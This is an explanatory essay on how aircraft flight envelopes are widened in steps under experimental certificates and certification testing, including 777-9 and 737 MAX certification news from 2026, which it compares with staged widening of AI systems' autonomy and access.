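# Flight-Test Envelope Expansion and Experimental Certificates: How Aircraft Limits Are Widened in Steps, and Whether AI Autonomy and Access Can Be Widened the Same Way

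## What is a flight envelope, and what lies between a first flight and a paying passenger?

A flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes, loads and weights within which an aircraft may fly. Engineers calculate it during design, and test crews later check the calculation through envelope expansion. They start in conditions that the engineers understand well and move towards the design limits in planned steps. In the United States, a new aircraft normally does this flying under an experimental certificate, which permits flight for a stated purpose such as research or showing compliance with the rules. The aircraft may carry airline passengers only after the regulator has issued a type certificate, which approves the design as meeting the airworthiness rules.

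In *Stage Three*, Bingelis (1989) explained to people who build aircraft at home that they expand the envelope by flying the aircraft in a variety of conditions and gradually approaching the limits they hope to establish. "Envelope" can therefore mean either the region the designers intend or the region somebody has already flown, and the two are easy to confuse. After a first flight, the flown region is tiny, perhaps a few speeds at modest height with half-full tanks. Testing expands it until it fills the intended region or the crew finds that the aircraft can't reach all of that region.

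### Two diagrams

On a chart with speed on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical, the conditions in which an aircraft can hold steady, level flight form a closed region. Embry-Riddle's *Airplane Performance Envelopes*, a textbook chapter from an American aeronautical university, describes what limits the aircraft at each edge. The left edge is the stall speed, below which the wing has to meet the air at so steep an angle that the flow separates from its upper surface and lift drops sharply. The top edge is the altitude at which the air is too thin for the engines and wings to support a further climb. The right edge is usually the speed at which drag equals the engines' maximum thrust, though in some aircraft buffet (shaking caused by shock waves on the wing) or flutter sets a lower limit. Flutter is a vibration of the wing, tail or control surface that draws energy from the airflow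 and can grow until the structure breaks.

The left edge has a simple formula. In level flight lift equals weight, and lift grows with the square of speed, so the stalling speed is

$$V_{\text{stall}} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\, S\, C_{L,\max}}}$$

where $W$ is the weight, $\rho$ the density of the air, $S$ the wing area and $C_{L,\max}$ the largest lift coefficient the wing can reach. A heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed. So does the same aircraft higher up, if one measures its true speed through the air. Flaps can raise $C_{L,\max}$ by perhaps half, according to Embry-Riddle, which lowers the stalling speed by about 18 per cent.

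The top edge is less clearly defined. The absolute ceiling is the altitude at which the best rate of climb falls to zero, and the service ceiling is, by convention, the altitude at which it falls to 100 feet a minute. An airliner may have to stay below both, because its fuselage can withstand only a limited difference between cabin and outside pressure, or because the crew must be able to descend quickly to breathable air if the cabin loses pressure. Some limits on the chart therefore depend on what would happen to the people inside if something else failed, and have little to do with what the aircraft can physically do.

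Another chart also has speed along the bottom, but puts load factor up the side. Load factor is lift divided by weight, and pilots express it in g: 1 g in level flight, 2 g in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. A pilot handbook from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives an example for a small aircraft. Its wing can produce at most 1 g at 64 mph, 2 g at 92 mph, 3 g at 112 mph and 4.4 g at 137 mph. These points form a curve, above which the aircraft stalls. The chart's upper edge is at 4.4 g, because beyond that load the airframe may bend permanently. The right edge is the redline, a vertical line at 225 mph, beyond which the structure may fail in any of several ways.

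The corner at 137 mph matters to anyone who flies in rough air. At lower speeds the wing stalls before it can overload the structure, while at higher speeds a hard pull on the stick can do damage. The handbook concludes that no combination of manoeuvre and gust can cause damage below this speed. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* says that the speed protects against a full, abrupt control movement under the assumptions of the design, but that a severe enough gust can still produce high loads. This more guarded account is the better one, since designers have to calculate gust loads separately.

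Each chart of this kind applies to one weight and one altitude, so an aircraft's full envelope requires many charts. A crew that has verified the limits on one chart has learned little about the limits with full tanks or at 35,000 feet.

Large airliners usually have load limits of about +2.5 g and −1 g. The structure must have an ultimate strength of at least 150 per cent of the limit load, or 3.75 g upwards. Engineers check this on the ground, not by testing to failure in flight. They mount a complete airframe in a rig and load it as the air would.

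### Why test crews fly faster than any airline will

Every airliner has a maximum operating speed, VMO. At high altitude, the limit is instead given as a Mach number, MMO (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), forbids crews to deliberately exceed these limits in climb, cruise or descent, except during authorised flight tests or pilot training. Engineers design the structure for a speed well above the operating limit, called the design dive speed, VD or MD. The gap between the operating limit and the dive speed has to be wide enough that a crew is highly unlikely to exceed the dive speed by accident.

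Light aircraft have a "never exceed" speed, while jets have a "maximum operating" speed. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says the wording for jets is milder because the effects of Mach number come on gradually, so exceeding the limit by a few hundredths of Mach barely reduces the control margin, although the handling becomes a little less predictable.

Under *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, a designer can meet the requirement for this gap simply by keeping the design cruising speed at or below 80 per cent of the dive speed. An aircraft with a design cruising speed of 320 knots then needs a structure designed for at least 400 knots. VMO may not exceed the design cruising speed, so an airline could fly the aircraft at no more than 320 knots.

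Or the designer may calculate the margin from an assumed upset. Something disturbs the aircraft at cruising speed, it descends for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below the original one, and the pilot then pulls out at 1.5 g. On that slope, gravity alone would add about 25 metres per second (nearly 50 knots) in 20 seconds, though rising drag offsets some of that gain. The designer must also calculate a margin for gusts, jet streams, instrument errors and differences between airframes, and use the larger of the two. At high altitude the margin may never fall below 0.05 Mach.

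An aircraft carrying passengers, then, may exceed VMO unintentionally. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), a report from a working group of manufacturers and regulators, states that at such speeds the aircraft must be free of flutter and excessive vibration, and must handle well enough for the pilot to return promptly to normal speeds. Calculations help show that it meets these requirements, but the rules also require a crew to test it at those speeds first. Test pilots therefore dive the aircraft to a demonstrated dive speed, VDF or MDF, which under the existing rule must exceed VMO by at least the minimum margin required between design cruising speed and design dive speed.

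The manufacturers in the group wanted as few and as short excursions near the dive speed as possible, because each one adds risk to the test programme. They also pointed out that gusts as strong as the rule assumes are very rare in service. A newer difficulty is that some aircraft carry software that automatically resists overspeed and that pilots cannot override, so a crew may be unable to reach the intended dive speed with everything working normally. The group proposed letting test crews disable or modify the protection for those flights. The manufacturers objected, reasonably it seems, to relying on this for handling tests, because an aircraft with modified control software does not fully represent the one passengers will board.

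Under the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), manufacturers must show that an aircraft is free from flutter up to 15 per cent beyond its dive-speed envelope. No one has to fly that fast, because manufacturers can show this mainly through analysis, supported by wind-tunnel models and ground tests. For the aircraft in the example, airlines would fly at up to 320 knots and test crews at up to about 400, while the analysis would extend to 460.

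Amateur builders use a cruder version of the same idea. Bingelis advised them to continue flutter tests to the designer's figure or to 10 per cent over the redline they plan to post in the cockpit. *The Envelope, Please*, in Kitplanes, advises owners to test at least beyond the part of the envelope they plan to use with passengers, because they owe their passengers that much.

### From the test rig to the airline seat

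The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, from the first briefing to the approval of the factory. Most of them consist of plans, reviews and meetings. Nearly all the flying falls in the fifth, so a list by what happens to the aircraft looks different from the regulator's own:

| Stage | What happens | Who is exposed to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ground tests | Engineers load the structure in a rig and run the engines and systems | Technicians near the equipment |
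| Taxi tests | Pilots drive the aircraft along the runway at rising speeds to check steering, brakes and controls | The crew and airfield staff |
| First flight | A small crew takes off, checks that the aircraft is controllable, and lands | The crew and people under the flight path |
| Expansion | Crews widen the speed, altitude and load limits, one test point at a time | The same groups, over many more flights and in harsher conditions |
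| Certification tests | The regulator's own pilots and inspectors join the testing | Company crews, regulator's staff and people below |
| Type certificate | The regulator approves the design | Nobody directly, though the decision opens the way to the public |
| Airline service | Airlines carry passengers inside the approved limits | Passengers, airline crews and people under the routes |

A test point is one planned combination of speed, altitude, load and configuration at which the crew collects data. Inspectors first check that the prototype matches the design on paper, and the regulator's staff then come aboard under a document called a Type Inspection Authorization. In practice the stages overlap more than the table suggests, since ground tests continue while other examples of the same aircraft are already flying. According to the FAA, certifying a new type takes between five and nine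 years in total.

The expansion stage also moves from less dangerous tests to more dangerous ones. Crews first make sure that the aircraft is controllable and reasonably stable in ordinary flight, then measure stall, climb, glide and cruise, and only then approach the edges of the envelope. Bingelis told builders to leave structural dives, flutter tests and spins until much later. He called the flutter series the most dangerous of all, because the vibration can destroy an aircraft before the pilot has time to react.

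The people in the table's last column differ in what they have agreed to. Test crews know the plan for the day, and on the riskier flights they may wear parachutes. A bystander is anyone exposed to a test who is not on the crew and has not agreed to take part. Regulators protect bystanders mainly by restricting where the aircraft may fly. A home-built aircraft, for instance, must spend its first 25 to 40 hours inside an assigned test area. Airline passengers choose to board, but they cannot judge the aircraft themselves, so they rely on its certificate.

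Only a handful of people are aboard while test crews expand the limits. When the aircraft carries the public, the permitted limits are narrower. The maximum permitted speed drops from the demonstrated dive speed to VMO, the maximum operating speed, so passengers fly in a smaller region than the test crew explored.

### Autonomy and access

Developers of AI systems also widen limits in steps, both on autonomy and on access. Autonomy is how much a system may do, and for how long, without a person approving each action. A company might begin with a coding assistant that stops for a programmer's approval before every command, and later let it work for a whole afternoon and hand over the finished change for review. Access is who may use the system. A developer might give a new model to a few dozen chosen firms in spring and open it to every subscriber in summer.

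An AI system's autonomy and people's access to it can change separately. A chatbot that only answers questions may have millions of users and almost no autonomy, while an agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) may run overnight inside the developer's own network with a great deal of autonomy and five users. Calling both kinds of widening "release" hides a distinction that is clear in aviation. Test crews first widen the aircraft's limits with very few people aboard, and passengers fly only afterwards, under tighter limits than the crew has tested.

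A record of what AI developers have done can show whether they already widen autonomy and access in steps like those that take an aircraft from test rig to passenger service. If they don't, it is harder to tell whether those steps could still guide them. An aircraft engineer can name the quantity that increases at each step and calculate in advance roughly where the danger begins, but it is far from obvious that anyone can do the same for an AI system.

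## What does an experimental certificate allow, and how does an aircraft leave that status?

Almost every civil aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it may fly. Standard certificates, which cover airliners, go only to aircraft of a type the FAA has approved. The FAA won't approve a new design without flight tests, so the aircraft needs another kind of certificate to fly them. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the FAA also issues special certificates for several other groups, including aircraft flying "for an experimental purpose".

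A company that applies for an experimental certificate must tell the FAA what it wants to do with the aircraft and where, but it does not have to prove that the aircraft meets the airworthiness rules.

### Purposes, paperwork and term

The holder may not fly the aircraft for anything but the stated purpose, though the list of possible purposes is longer than the name suggests:

| Purpose | What the holder may do | Term |
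|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Test new designs, equipment, installations, operating techniques or uses | 3 years, or less if the FAA says so; renewable |
| Showing compliance | Fly the tests that support a type certificate or a major design change | As above |
| Crew training | Train the applicant's own flight crews | As above |
| Market surveys | Survey the market, demonstrate the aircraft to buyers, train customers' crews | As above |
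| Exhibition and air racing | Fly in shows, films and races, practise for them and travel to them | Unlimited, unless the FAA has good cause to set a period |
| Amateur-built aircraft | Fly an aircraft that amateurs mostly built themselves, for education or recreation | As above |
| Kit-built and light-sport aircraft | Fly certain small aircraft assembled from kits or formerly in the light-sport category | As above |

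The last three rows have little to do with testing a new type. A retired military jet at an air show can have the same class of certificate as a prototype airliner, so a spectator can learn little from the word "experimental" on a fuselage. A manufacturer working towards a type certificate mainly needs the first two purposes. Research and development covers the flights in which its crews explore what the aircraft does, and showing compliance covers those in which they collect the official evidence.

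The FAA rewrote much of this list in July 2025, in an amendment concerned mostly with light-sport aircraft. The change that matters for manufacturers is that certificates for testing, training and market surveys now last three years instead of one. A seven-year test programme therefore needs two renewals, where it would previously have needed six. This reduces paperwork for manufacturers and the FAA, but it also removes some of the fixed dates on which the FAA would have reviewed the programme. The FAA can still set a shorter term or suspend a certificate at any point.

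The application is brief. The applicant states the purpose, supplies enough data to identify the aircraft (photographs will do), estimates how long the experiment will take or how many flights it needs, and names the areas in which the aircraft will fly. The applicant also submits drawings or photographs from three sides, unless the aircraft is a converted version of a certificated type that looks much the same from outside. The list does not include stress calculations or flutter analysis. After inspecting the aircraft, however, the FAA may demand any further information it finds necessary "to safeguard the general public", though the list does not mention the crew's safety.

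Sales flights must meet extra conditions because they carry outsiders. Before a manufacturer may use an aircraft for market surveys, demonstrations or customer crew training, it must show that the aircraft has flown for at least 50 hours and that an inspection and maintenance programme is in place. An altered version of a type that already has a certificate needs only five hours, and the FAA may reduce either figure if the applicant gives good reasons. A busy test aircraft can reach 50 hours within a few weeks, long before its crews have flown near the edges of the envelope. The rule presumably works because a sales pilot has no reason to go near those edges with a customer aboard.

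### Where the aircraft may fly, and with whom

Under the basic rule on location, eCFR's *Flight test areas*, crews may test an aircraft only over open water or sparsely populated areas, and only where air traffic is light. The rule applies to anyone who tests an aircraft, whatever its certificate.

Section 91.319 of the same regulations adds limits for every aircraft with an experimental certificate. The pilot must stay inside an area the FAA has assigned until someone has shown that the aircraft is controllable throughout its normal range of speeds and all planned manoeuvres, and has no hazardous characteristics or design features. The operator may not carry people or property for payment, must tell everyone aboard that the aircraft is experimental, and needs the FAA's permission to fly over densely populated areas. Manufacturers need this permission because their airfields are often in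 or near cities. Boeing, for example, flies many of its tests from Boeing Field, a few miles south of downtown Seattle.

These limits reduce the number of people under the aircraft, not the chance of an accident. If a crash spreads wreckage over one hectare (0.01 square kilometres), that area would contain about 30 people on average in a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, and 0.03 in farmland with 3 people per square kilometre. Flying over the farmland instead of the city therefore reduces the expected harm on the ground a thousandfold, but it doesn't make the aircraft any safer for its crew.

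So the crew carries most of the risk. The law allows this but requires some protection. For official certification flights, § 21.35 requires the applicant to provide for emergency exit and parachutes. The FAA also commonly limits the people aboard a test aircraft to those essential to the flight.

The assigned area is the only limit here that depends on evidence from the aircraft. The crew must stay inside it until they have shown that the aircraft is controllable and found no hazardous traits. They only have to show this across the normal range of speeds, so an aircraft can leave its assigned area long before anyone has flown it to its dive speed. The location rule for flight tests still requires the crew to do that later dive over water or empty land.

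### A legal definition of envelope expansion

The rules for rockets use the phrase "envelope expansion", which appears in neither the rules on airworthiness certificates nor the sentence on flight test areas. FAA's *Experimental Permits for Reusable Suborbital Rockets* describes a permit that a company may choose instead of a full licence while it develops a reusable vehicle. A suborbital vehicle climbs very high, possibly into space, and comes down without going into orbit. The permit allows research and development, showing compliance with the licensing rules, and crew training, which closely match what a manufacturer may do with a prototype aircraft. In a 2024 rule, *US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (Federal Register), the FAA widened the permit to cover launches and re-entries of more kinds of reusable suborbital vehicle.

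Section 437.3 of eCFR's *Experimental Permits* defines envelope expansion as any part of a flight in which the operator plans to subject the vehicle to an altitude, velocity, acceleration or burn duration that will "exceed a level or duration successfully verified during an earlier flight".

This definition is narrower than the one test crews use. It covers only planned excursions, so a rocket that accidentally overshoots its intended speed has not expanded its envelope in the legal sense. An earlier flight must have successfully verified the level being exceeded, so a speed at which the rocket broke up does not count. Weight is not among the four quantities the definition lists, so a flight with a much heavier load at a familiar speed would fall outside it, although an aircraft engineer would treat the new weight as a new part of the envelope. The definition also sets no limit on the size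 of a step, so doubling the top speed in one flight would count as envelope expansion, just as a one per cent increase would.

Envelope expansion is classed as a "key flight-safety event", as are main-engine ignition and stage separation, and this restricts where it can take place. During such an event, the vehicle's instantaneous impact point (roughly, where it would hit the ground if its thrust stopped at that moment) must lie over an unpopulated or sparsely populated area, with an allowance for scatter. The operating area may not contain or adjoin a densely populated place or busy roads, railways or shipping. If a flight would endanger the public, the operator must abort it.

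Rocket operators must also do a formal hazard analysis, which the application for an experimental aircraft certificate does not include. They must reduce the likelihood of any condition that could kill or seriously injure a member of the public to "extremely remote", but the analysis sets no matching limit for crew deaths. The two sets of rules were written decades apart for very different machines, yet both limit risk to the public more strictly than risk to the crew, which suggests a settled view of what a test permit is for.

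The rocket rules are stricter about anomalies. The operator must record every anomaly in a safety-critical system, find all its root causes and make every correction before the next flight. Aircraft manufacturers also investigate faults between test flights, but during their own exploratory flying they do so mostly under company procedures. A comparable federal duty to stop applies to them only once official certification tests begin.

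### Special flight permits, provisional certificates and the European permit

The FAA issues special flight permits for aircraft that fit neither the experimental nor the standard certificate but can still fly safely. An airliner with a damaged wing flap, for example, no longer meets the airworthiness rules but may still be able to reach a repair base at low speed. The aircraft must be capable of safe flight, and the permit lasts only for the period stated on it. Operators use these permits to fly to a place of repair or storage, deliver or export an aircraft, or move it out of danger. Manufacturers use them to test each newly built aircraft and then demonstrate it to the customer. A permit can also allow extra weight for a long ferry flight, but only for fuel, the equipment needed to carry it, and navigation equipment.

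The applicant for a special flight permit has to describe the route, the crew and the ways in which the aircraft fails to comply. The operator of a damaged airliner can list those failures, but the maker of a prototype flying under an experimental certificate is flying it partly to discover them.

Provisional certificates are much less well known. The FAA can give one to an aircraft that is far along in certification but has not finished it. eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* allows the holder to continue the certification work, train crews, demonstrate the aircraft to prospective buyers, survey the market, check instruments that do not affect basic airworthiness, and do service testing, which means using the aircraft much as a customer would to see how it holds up. Crew training may include simulated airline operations, so an airline could, for instance, fly its future timetable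 with crews and ground staff but no paying passengers.

The operator may carry people who have "a proper interest" in these activities, or whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have specifically authorised. It must tell each of them that the aircraft is provisionally certificated. It may not sell tickets unless the FAA's executive director of Flight Standards authorises air transportation.

The limits on location are also looser, except that test flights of a provisionally certificated aircraft must still take place over open water or sparsely populated land. For other uses, the operator needs approved procedures for any airport where the take-off or approach crosses a populated area. If the manufacturer or the FAA finds that safe operation requires a change to the design, construction or operation, the operator must stop flying the aircraft until the change has been made and the FAA has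 approved it.

The European Union handles most of this range with one document, the permit to fly. It covers development flying, showing compliance, crew training, market surveys, air shows and ferry flights, and for test purposes it lasts at most 12 months. EASA, or a design company it has authorised, first approves the flight conditions, which specify the aircraft's configuration and limits, the airspace and the people aboard. A competent authority or an authorised company then issues the permit. For the conditions to be approved, the applicant must justify that the aircraft can fly safely within them. The American application for an experimental certificate contains no such general statement, although the FAA may ask for more information. On paper, the European applicant therefore has more to justify before the first flight. It is harder to say how much this matters in practice, because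 any sensible manufacturer would satisfy itself that a prototype can fly safely before letting it take off.

Electric air taxis have somewhat blurred the boundary between testing and service. In September 2025, following a June executive order, the US Department of Transportation launched the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eVTOLs are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically). The programme pairs state and local governments with companies in at least five projects, and it ends three years after the first project starts operating. Developers including Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation planned to take part with aircraft that did not yet have type certificates. The programme lets companies practise flying such aircraft on real routes, working with airports and local authorities. The order did not repeal the ban on carrying people for payment under an experimental certificate, so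 a company that wanted to sell seats before certification would need an exemption or some other approval. The FAA decides for each project whether members of the public can fly aboard.

### What has to happen before the official tests

An aircraft on its way to a type certificate goes through more than one stage of testing before it leaves experimental status. Company crews fly it first, often for years. The manufacturer must then qualify for FAA testing.

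Section 21.33 of the federal regulations requires the manufacturer to inspect its product before presenting it to the FAA. The materials must match the specifications, the parts the drawings, and the construction and assembly the processes in the approved design data. After the manufacturer has shown this, it may not change the aircraft before the FAA's test unless the FAA agrees. Engineers call this a frozen configuration. If mechanics stiffened the tail after the inspection, for example, the FAA's pilots would be testing a different aircraft from the one the manufacturer intends to sell.

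Section 21.35 then lists what must be in place before the official flight tests. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, has passed the necessary ground inspections and tests, and conforms to the design. The FAA must also have a report of the results of the manufacturer's own flight tests, which for an airliner the company's test pilot has to sign. The manufacturer's pilots should already have flown the same conditions before the regulator's pilots fly the aircraft, so the official tests mostly check results that the FAA has seen on paper. The company's crew therefore makes the first flight into an unknown part of the envelope, which is usually the most dangerous one. The official tests also include either 150 or 300 hours of flying to see whether the aircraft and its equipment work reliably.

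The FAA opens these tests by issuing a Type Inspection Authorization (TIA), which specifies what the agency's inspectors will examine and what its pilots will fly. FAA staff also identify what could go wrong on the planned flights, set out measures to prevent it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a deliberate stall at low altitude, for example, the measures might include a minimum height, a smaller crew and a limit on wind. A TIA means that the FAA considers the aircraft ready for official testing, which it must still pass.

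Under § 21.35(e), the manufacturer must also stop the official flights if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if the aircraft fails to comply with a requirement in a way that could make further data meaningless or further testing unduly hazardous. It cannot resume them until it has shown that it has taken corrective action.

The word "unwilling" gives the pilot unusual power. A programme manager with a late aircraft can't order the flight and settle the argument afterwards. The manufacturer has to show that it has corrected something, and the pilot doesn't have to prove that the aircraft is unsafe. In practice the rule is probably weaker than its wording, since a company chooses its test pilots and could look for a more willing one, and a pilot who refuses often may worry about the next assignment. Still, the rule reverses the usual burden of proof when schedule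 pressure is likely to be greatest.

The rule also stops testing when the data would be meaningless, even if continuing might be quite safe. Suppose engineers discover halfway through a series of landing tests that the brakes do not match the drawings. If they continued, the results would not count, but the pressure to use them anyway would grow with every flight.

### The Boeing 777-9 in December 2026

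The FAA can authorise official testing in portions. For Boeing's 777-9, a twin-engine airliner for more than 400 passengers, it has issued a series of authorisations, each for a different group of tests. Boeing originally planned for the aircraft to enter service in 2020, but in December 2026 it is still in certification.

Boeing received approval for the second phase in early 2025 and expected the third by the end of September. Aviation News Online's *Boeing narrows third quarter losses* quoted Jay Malave, Boeing's finance chief, as saying that the company and the FAA were still working through "the supporting analysis that enables the next phase". Boeing moved its first delivery to 2027 and, as Aerospace America reported, took a pre-tax charge of $4.9 billion. The FAA approved the third phase in early November 2025, only about five weeks after Boeing's original date. Malave said Boeing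 had also revised its estimate of how long it would take to enter the later phases, which helps explain the size of the charge. Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025), citing the trade publication The Air Current, described the newly approved phase as the third of five major phases and the largest single round of evaluations in the programme.

In 2026 the FAA approved a further portion, Phase 4B, which let the agency's pilots and engineers take part in another set of certification flights, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*. On 16 July, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) reported that the FAA had granted all the authorisations except TIA 5 and those for ETOPS, the rules under which twin-engine aircraft may fly far from any airport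 where they could land in an emergency. The test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours on roughly 1,700 flights, and Boeing had completed 50 per cent of the planned certification testing.

Flight hours can run well ahead of official testing, as they do in those figures, because a manufacturer accumulates hours from the first day, while progress towards certification depends on tests that the FAA has authorised and accepts. An aircraft waiting for the next TIA can keep flying and still make little official progress.

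The 777-9's engine, the GE9X, then needed a late design change, which raised the risk of delay. The FAA had certified the engine in September 2020, after about 5,000 hours of testing by its maker, GE Aerospace. In February 2026 the company disclosed that it was looking into the durability of a seal inside the engine, and further tests confirmed that the seal would not last as long as required. GE redesigned it and has delivered engines with the new seal to Boeing since August. In September GE's finance chief, Rahul Ghai, said he was confident that the problem would not delay the aircraft's entry into service, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was more cautious, warning the same month that certification could drag into 2027 because of an engine issue, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t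 Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says*.

The Russian site iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X*, citing the magazine FlightGlobal, reported the FAA's position of 22 October. The agency will not certify the 777-9 until it has approved the new seal, but Boeing does not have to fit that seal to the engines used for the ETOPS tests. GE was aiming for approval by the end of the year. A later article, *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026) ("The long-awaited Boeing 777-9 is delayed again"), claimed that Boeing cannot complete the remaining ETOPS tests before the FAA approves the change. The October account is more convincing because it rests on an FAA statement and distinguishes the equipment needed for a test from that needed for certification. It also fits the logic of a frozen configuration,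 since the FAA can accept a known difference in a test aircraft if it does not affect what the test measures, but the approved design has to include the part that airlines will fly with.

CAPA's summary of Boeing's October results, *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026), mentioned continuing certification flights and a first delivery in 2027, but no new authorisation. It is unclear whether the FAA has granted TIA 5 or the ETOPS authorisations since July. Airlines have become less hopeful about the date. Boeing told Lufthansa, the first customer, that its first aircraft would not arrive in the first quarter of 2027. The airline now expects it in the second quarter, though this is not guaranteed. Khaleej Times' *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year* (2026) reported on 10 November that Tim Clark, president of Emirates, hoped for three to five aircraft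 late in 2027 and called Boeing "fairly vague" about the number. Later that month, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said certification was heading for another delay. Boeing's target is still "2027", but a target that covers a whole year can allow for several months of delay without being changed.

### From the last test flight to the first passenger

Two smaller Boeing aircraft completed the same process in 2026. By mid-July, Boeing had finished the 737-7's certification flying, after 441 flights and 686 hours in the air, and had completed 95 per cent of the documents the FAA required. The FAA approved the aircraft in August. The 737-10 had done 98 per cent of its certification flying in July, but Boeing still had to submit safety assessments and was only 60 per cent of the way through one of the reviews of how it had developed the aircraft's systems. The FAA approved the 737-10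 in October. For both aircraft, the last obstacle was largely paperwork about whether the evidence was complete.

The FAA can approve an aircraft despite a fault that emerges late in certification. In September 2026 Boeing disclosed a problem in the 737 MAX's navigation software. Daily Sabah's *Boeing 737 Max 10 gets FAA approval, clearing way for deliveries* reported that the FAA decided the problem posed no safety concern and certified the 737-10 without first requiring a repair. Two agencies can also reach their decisions at different times. The first customer for the 737-10 is the Canadian airline WestJet, so Boeing also needed Canada's approval before it could deliver the aircraft.

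Approving a new model can also require changes to aircraft already in service. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the 737-10's certification gave airlines until October 2029 to update their existing 737 MAX aircraft. The updates include a system that deals with false readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air.

After type certification, every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer of a new airliner from an approved production line is entitled to a standard certificate without further proof, although the FAA may inspect the aircraft to check that it matches the design and is in condition for safe operation. The certificate does not expire as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and its owner maintains it according to the rules.

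The test aircraft themselves are often harder to move out of experimental status. They may have early versions of parts, holes drilled for instruments, and a history of loads that no airline would choose to put on a new aircraft. To carry paying passengers, such an aircraft must conform to the approved design and pass inspection, so mechanics may have to replace much of it. Some manufacturers do that work and sell the aircraft, while others keep it on an experimental certificate to test the next set of changes.

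## How do test crews widen a speed, altitude or load limit step by step?

Crews widen a limit by repeating a short cycle at every test point. Engineers first predict how the aircraft will respond, such as how far the wing will bend or how quickly a vibration will die away. The crew then flies the aircraft to the test point and holds it there while sensors record the response. Engineers compare the recording with the prediction, usually while the aircraft is still in the air, and the test director decides whether the crew moves to the next point, repeats this one or stops.

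A team may stop even though nothing came near a limit. Suppose engineers expect a wing to carry 60 per cent of its limit load in a 2 g turn and 75 per cent at 2.5 g, but at 2 g the strain gauges (sensors that measure tiny stretches in the structure) already show 75 per cent. The wing is safe at that load, but the measurement exceeds the prediction by a quarter. If the load at 2.5 g exceeds its prediction by the same proportion, it will reach about 94 per cent of the limit, so the team has to find the error before it goes on.

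Crews repeat a point when the pilot misses the planned speed or the recording is too noisy to use. In *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, a paper on how US Air Force and NASA teams prepare for this work, Hashii and Thompson warn that too many repeats tire and frustrate the pilot, who then becomes more likely to overload the aircraft by accident. They recommend that pilots qualify specially for load and flutter tests and rehearse the manoeuvres in a simulator with the engineers who will monitor the flight. They write that people on new programmes tend to resist this because they believe any test pilot can fly any test.

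### Where to begin and what to change

Crews fly the first test points in the middle of the envelope, where mistakes are least dangerous. The aircraft is well above its stalling speed, well below any speed at which engineers expect flutter, and high enough to recover if something goes wrong. Wind-tunnel data and calculations are also most reliable there. A 5 per cent error in them would not endanger the crew, and engineers can correct the model before anyone relies on it near an edge.

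From there, crews try to change one quantity at a time. If they raised speed, altitude and load together and the tail began to shake, engineers couldn't quickly tell which change was responsible.

Speed itself has to be split in two. The forces on the structure depend on dynamic pressure, while the position of shock waves depends on Mach number, and flutter depends on both. The two are linked by

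$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 \approx 0.7\,p\,M^2$$

where $q$ is the dynamic pressure, $\rho$ the air density, $V$ the true airspeed, $p$ the air pressure outside and $M$ the Mach number. At Mach 0.95, an aircraft at 20,000 feet meets nearly three times the dynamic pressure it would meet at 43,000 feet. A crew can therefore reach a new Mach number in thin air first, where the forces are small, and repeat it lower down.

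Test crews raise load in a separate series of steps. Hashii and Thompson give the example of a planned pause between testing to 80 per cent of the design limit load and going on to 100 per cent. The team uses the pause to discuss what has gone well and badly, ideally with a moderator who knows the project but has no emotional stake in it.

Crews can't test speed, altitude and load completely separately. A pilot who dives to reach a high speed also loses altitude, and adds load when pulling out. Engineers therefore have to clear the load for the pull-out before they clear the dive.

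### Telemetry, chase aircraft, parachutes and abort limits

Telemetry is the radio link that sends sensor readings to a control room on the ground. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes how crews worked before it. In the 1940s, instruments aboard the aircraft recorded vibrations on photographic paper, which someone had to develop before anyone could read it, and flutter engineers sometimes flew along to do the analysis. By the 1950s, telemetry let them work on the ground, though with only 8 to 12 channels of data. Later systems carried hundreds. Telemetry takes some people out of danger and lets many specialists watch the same manoeuvre at once. According to Hashii and Thompson, the control room is used to make sure the aircraft stays inside its test limits and to predict in real time how it will behave at the next test point.

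A chase aircraft flies alongside the test aircraft. Its crew can spot a loose panel or a fuel leak that no sensor covers, and can compare airspeed and altitude readings between the two aircraft. On some tests, the test aircraft also carries a recovery parachute in its tail. If the controls cannot bring the aircraft out of a dive or a deep stall, the test crew deploys the parachute, whose drag slows the aircraft or helps bring its nose to a safe angle. If that fails too, the crew can bail out with their own parachutes.

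An abort limit is a value, fixed before the flight, at which the crew breaks off the test. It may be a speed, a load, a minimum altitude or a level of damping, which is the rate at which a vibration dies away. The team settles it beforehand partly because people argue badly with a half-finished test in front of them, but mostly because there may be no time. Once damping turns negative, a vibration of frequency $f$ doubles in size in roughly

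$$t_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{2\pi f\,|\zeta|}$$

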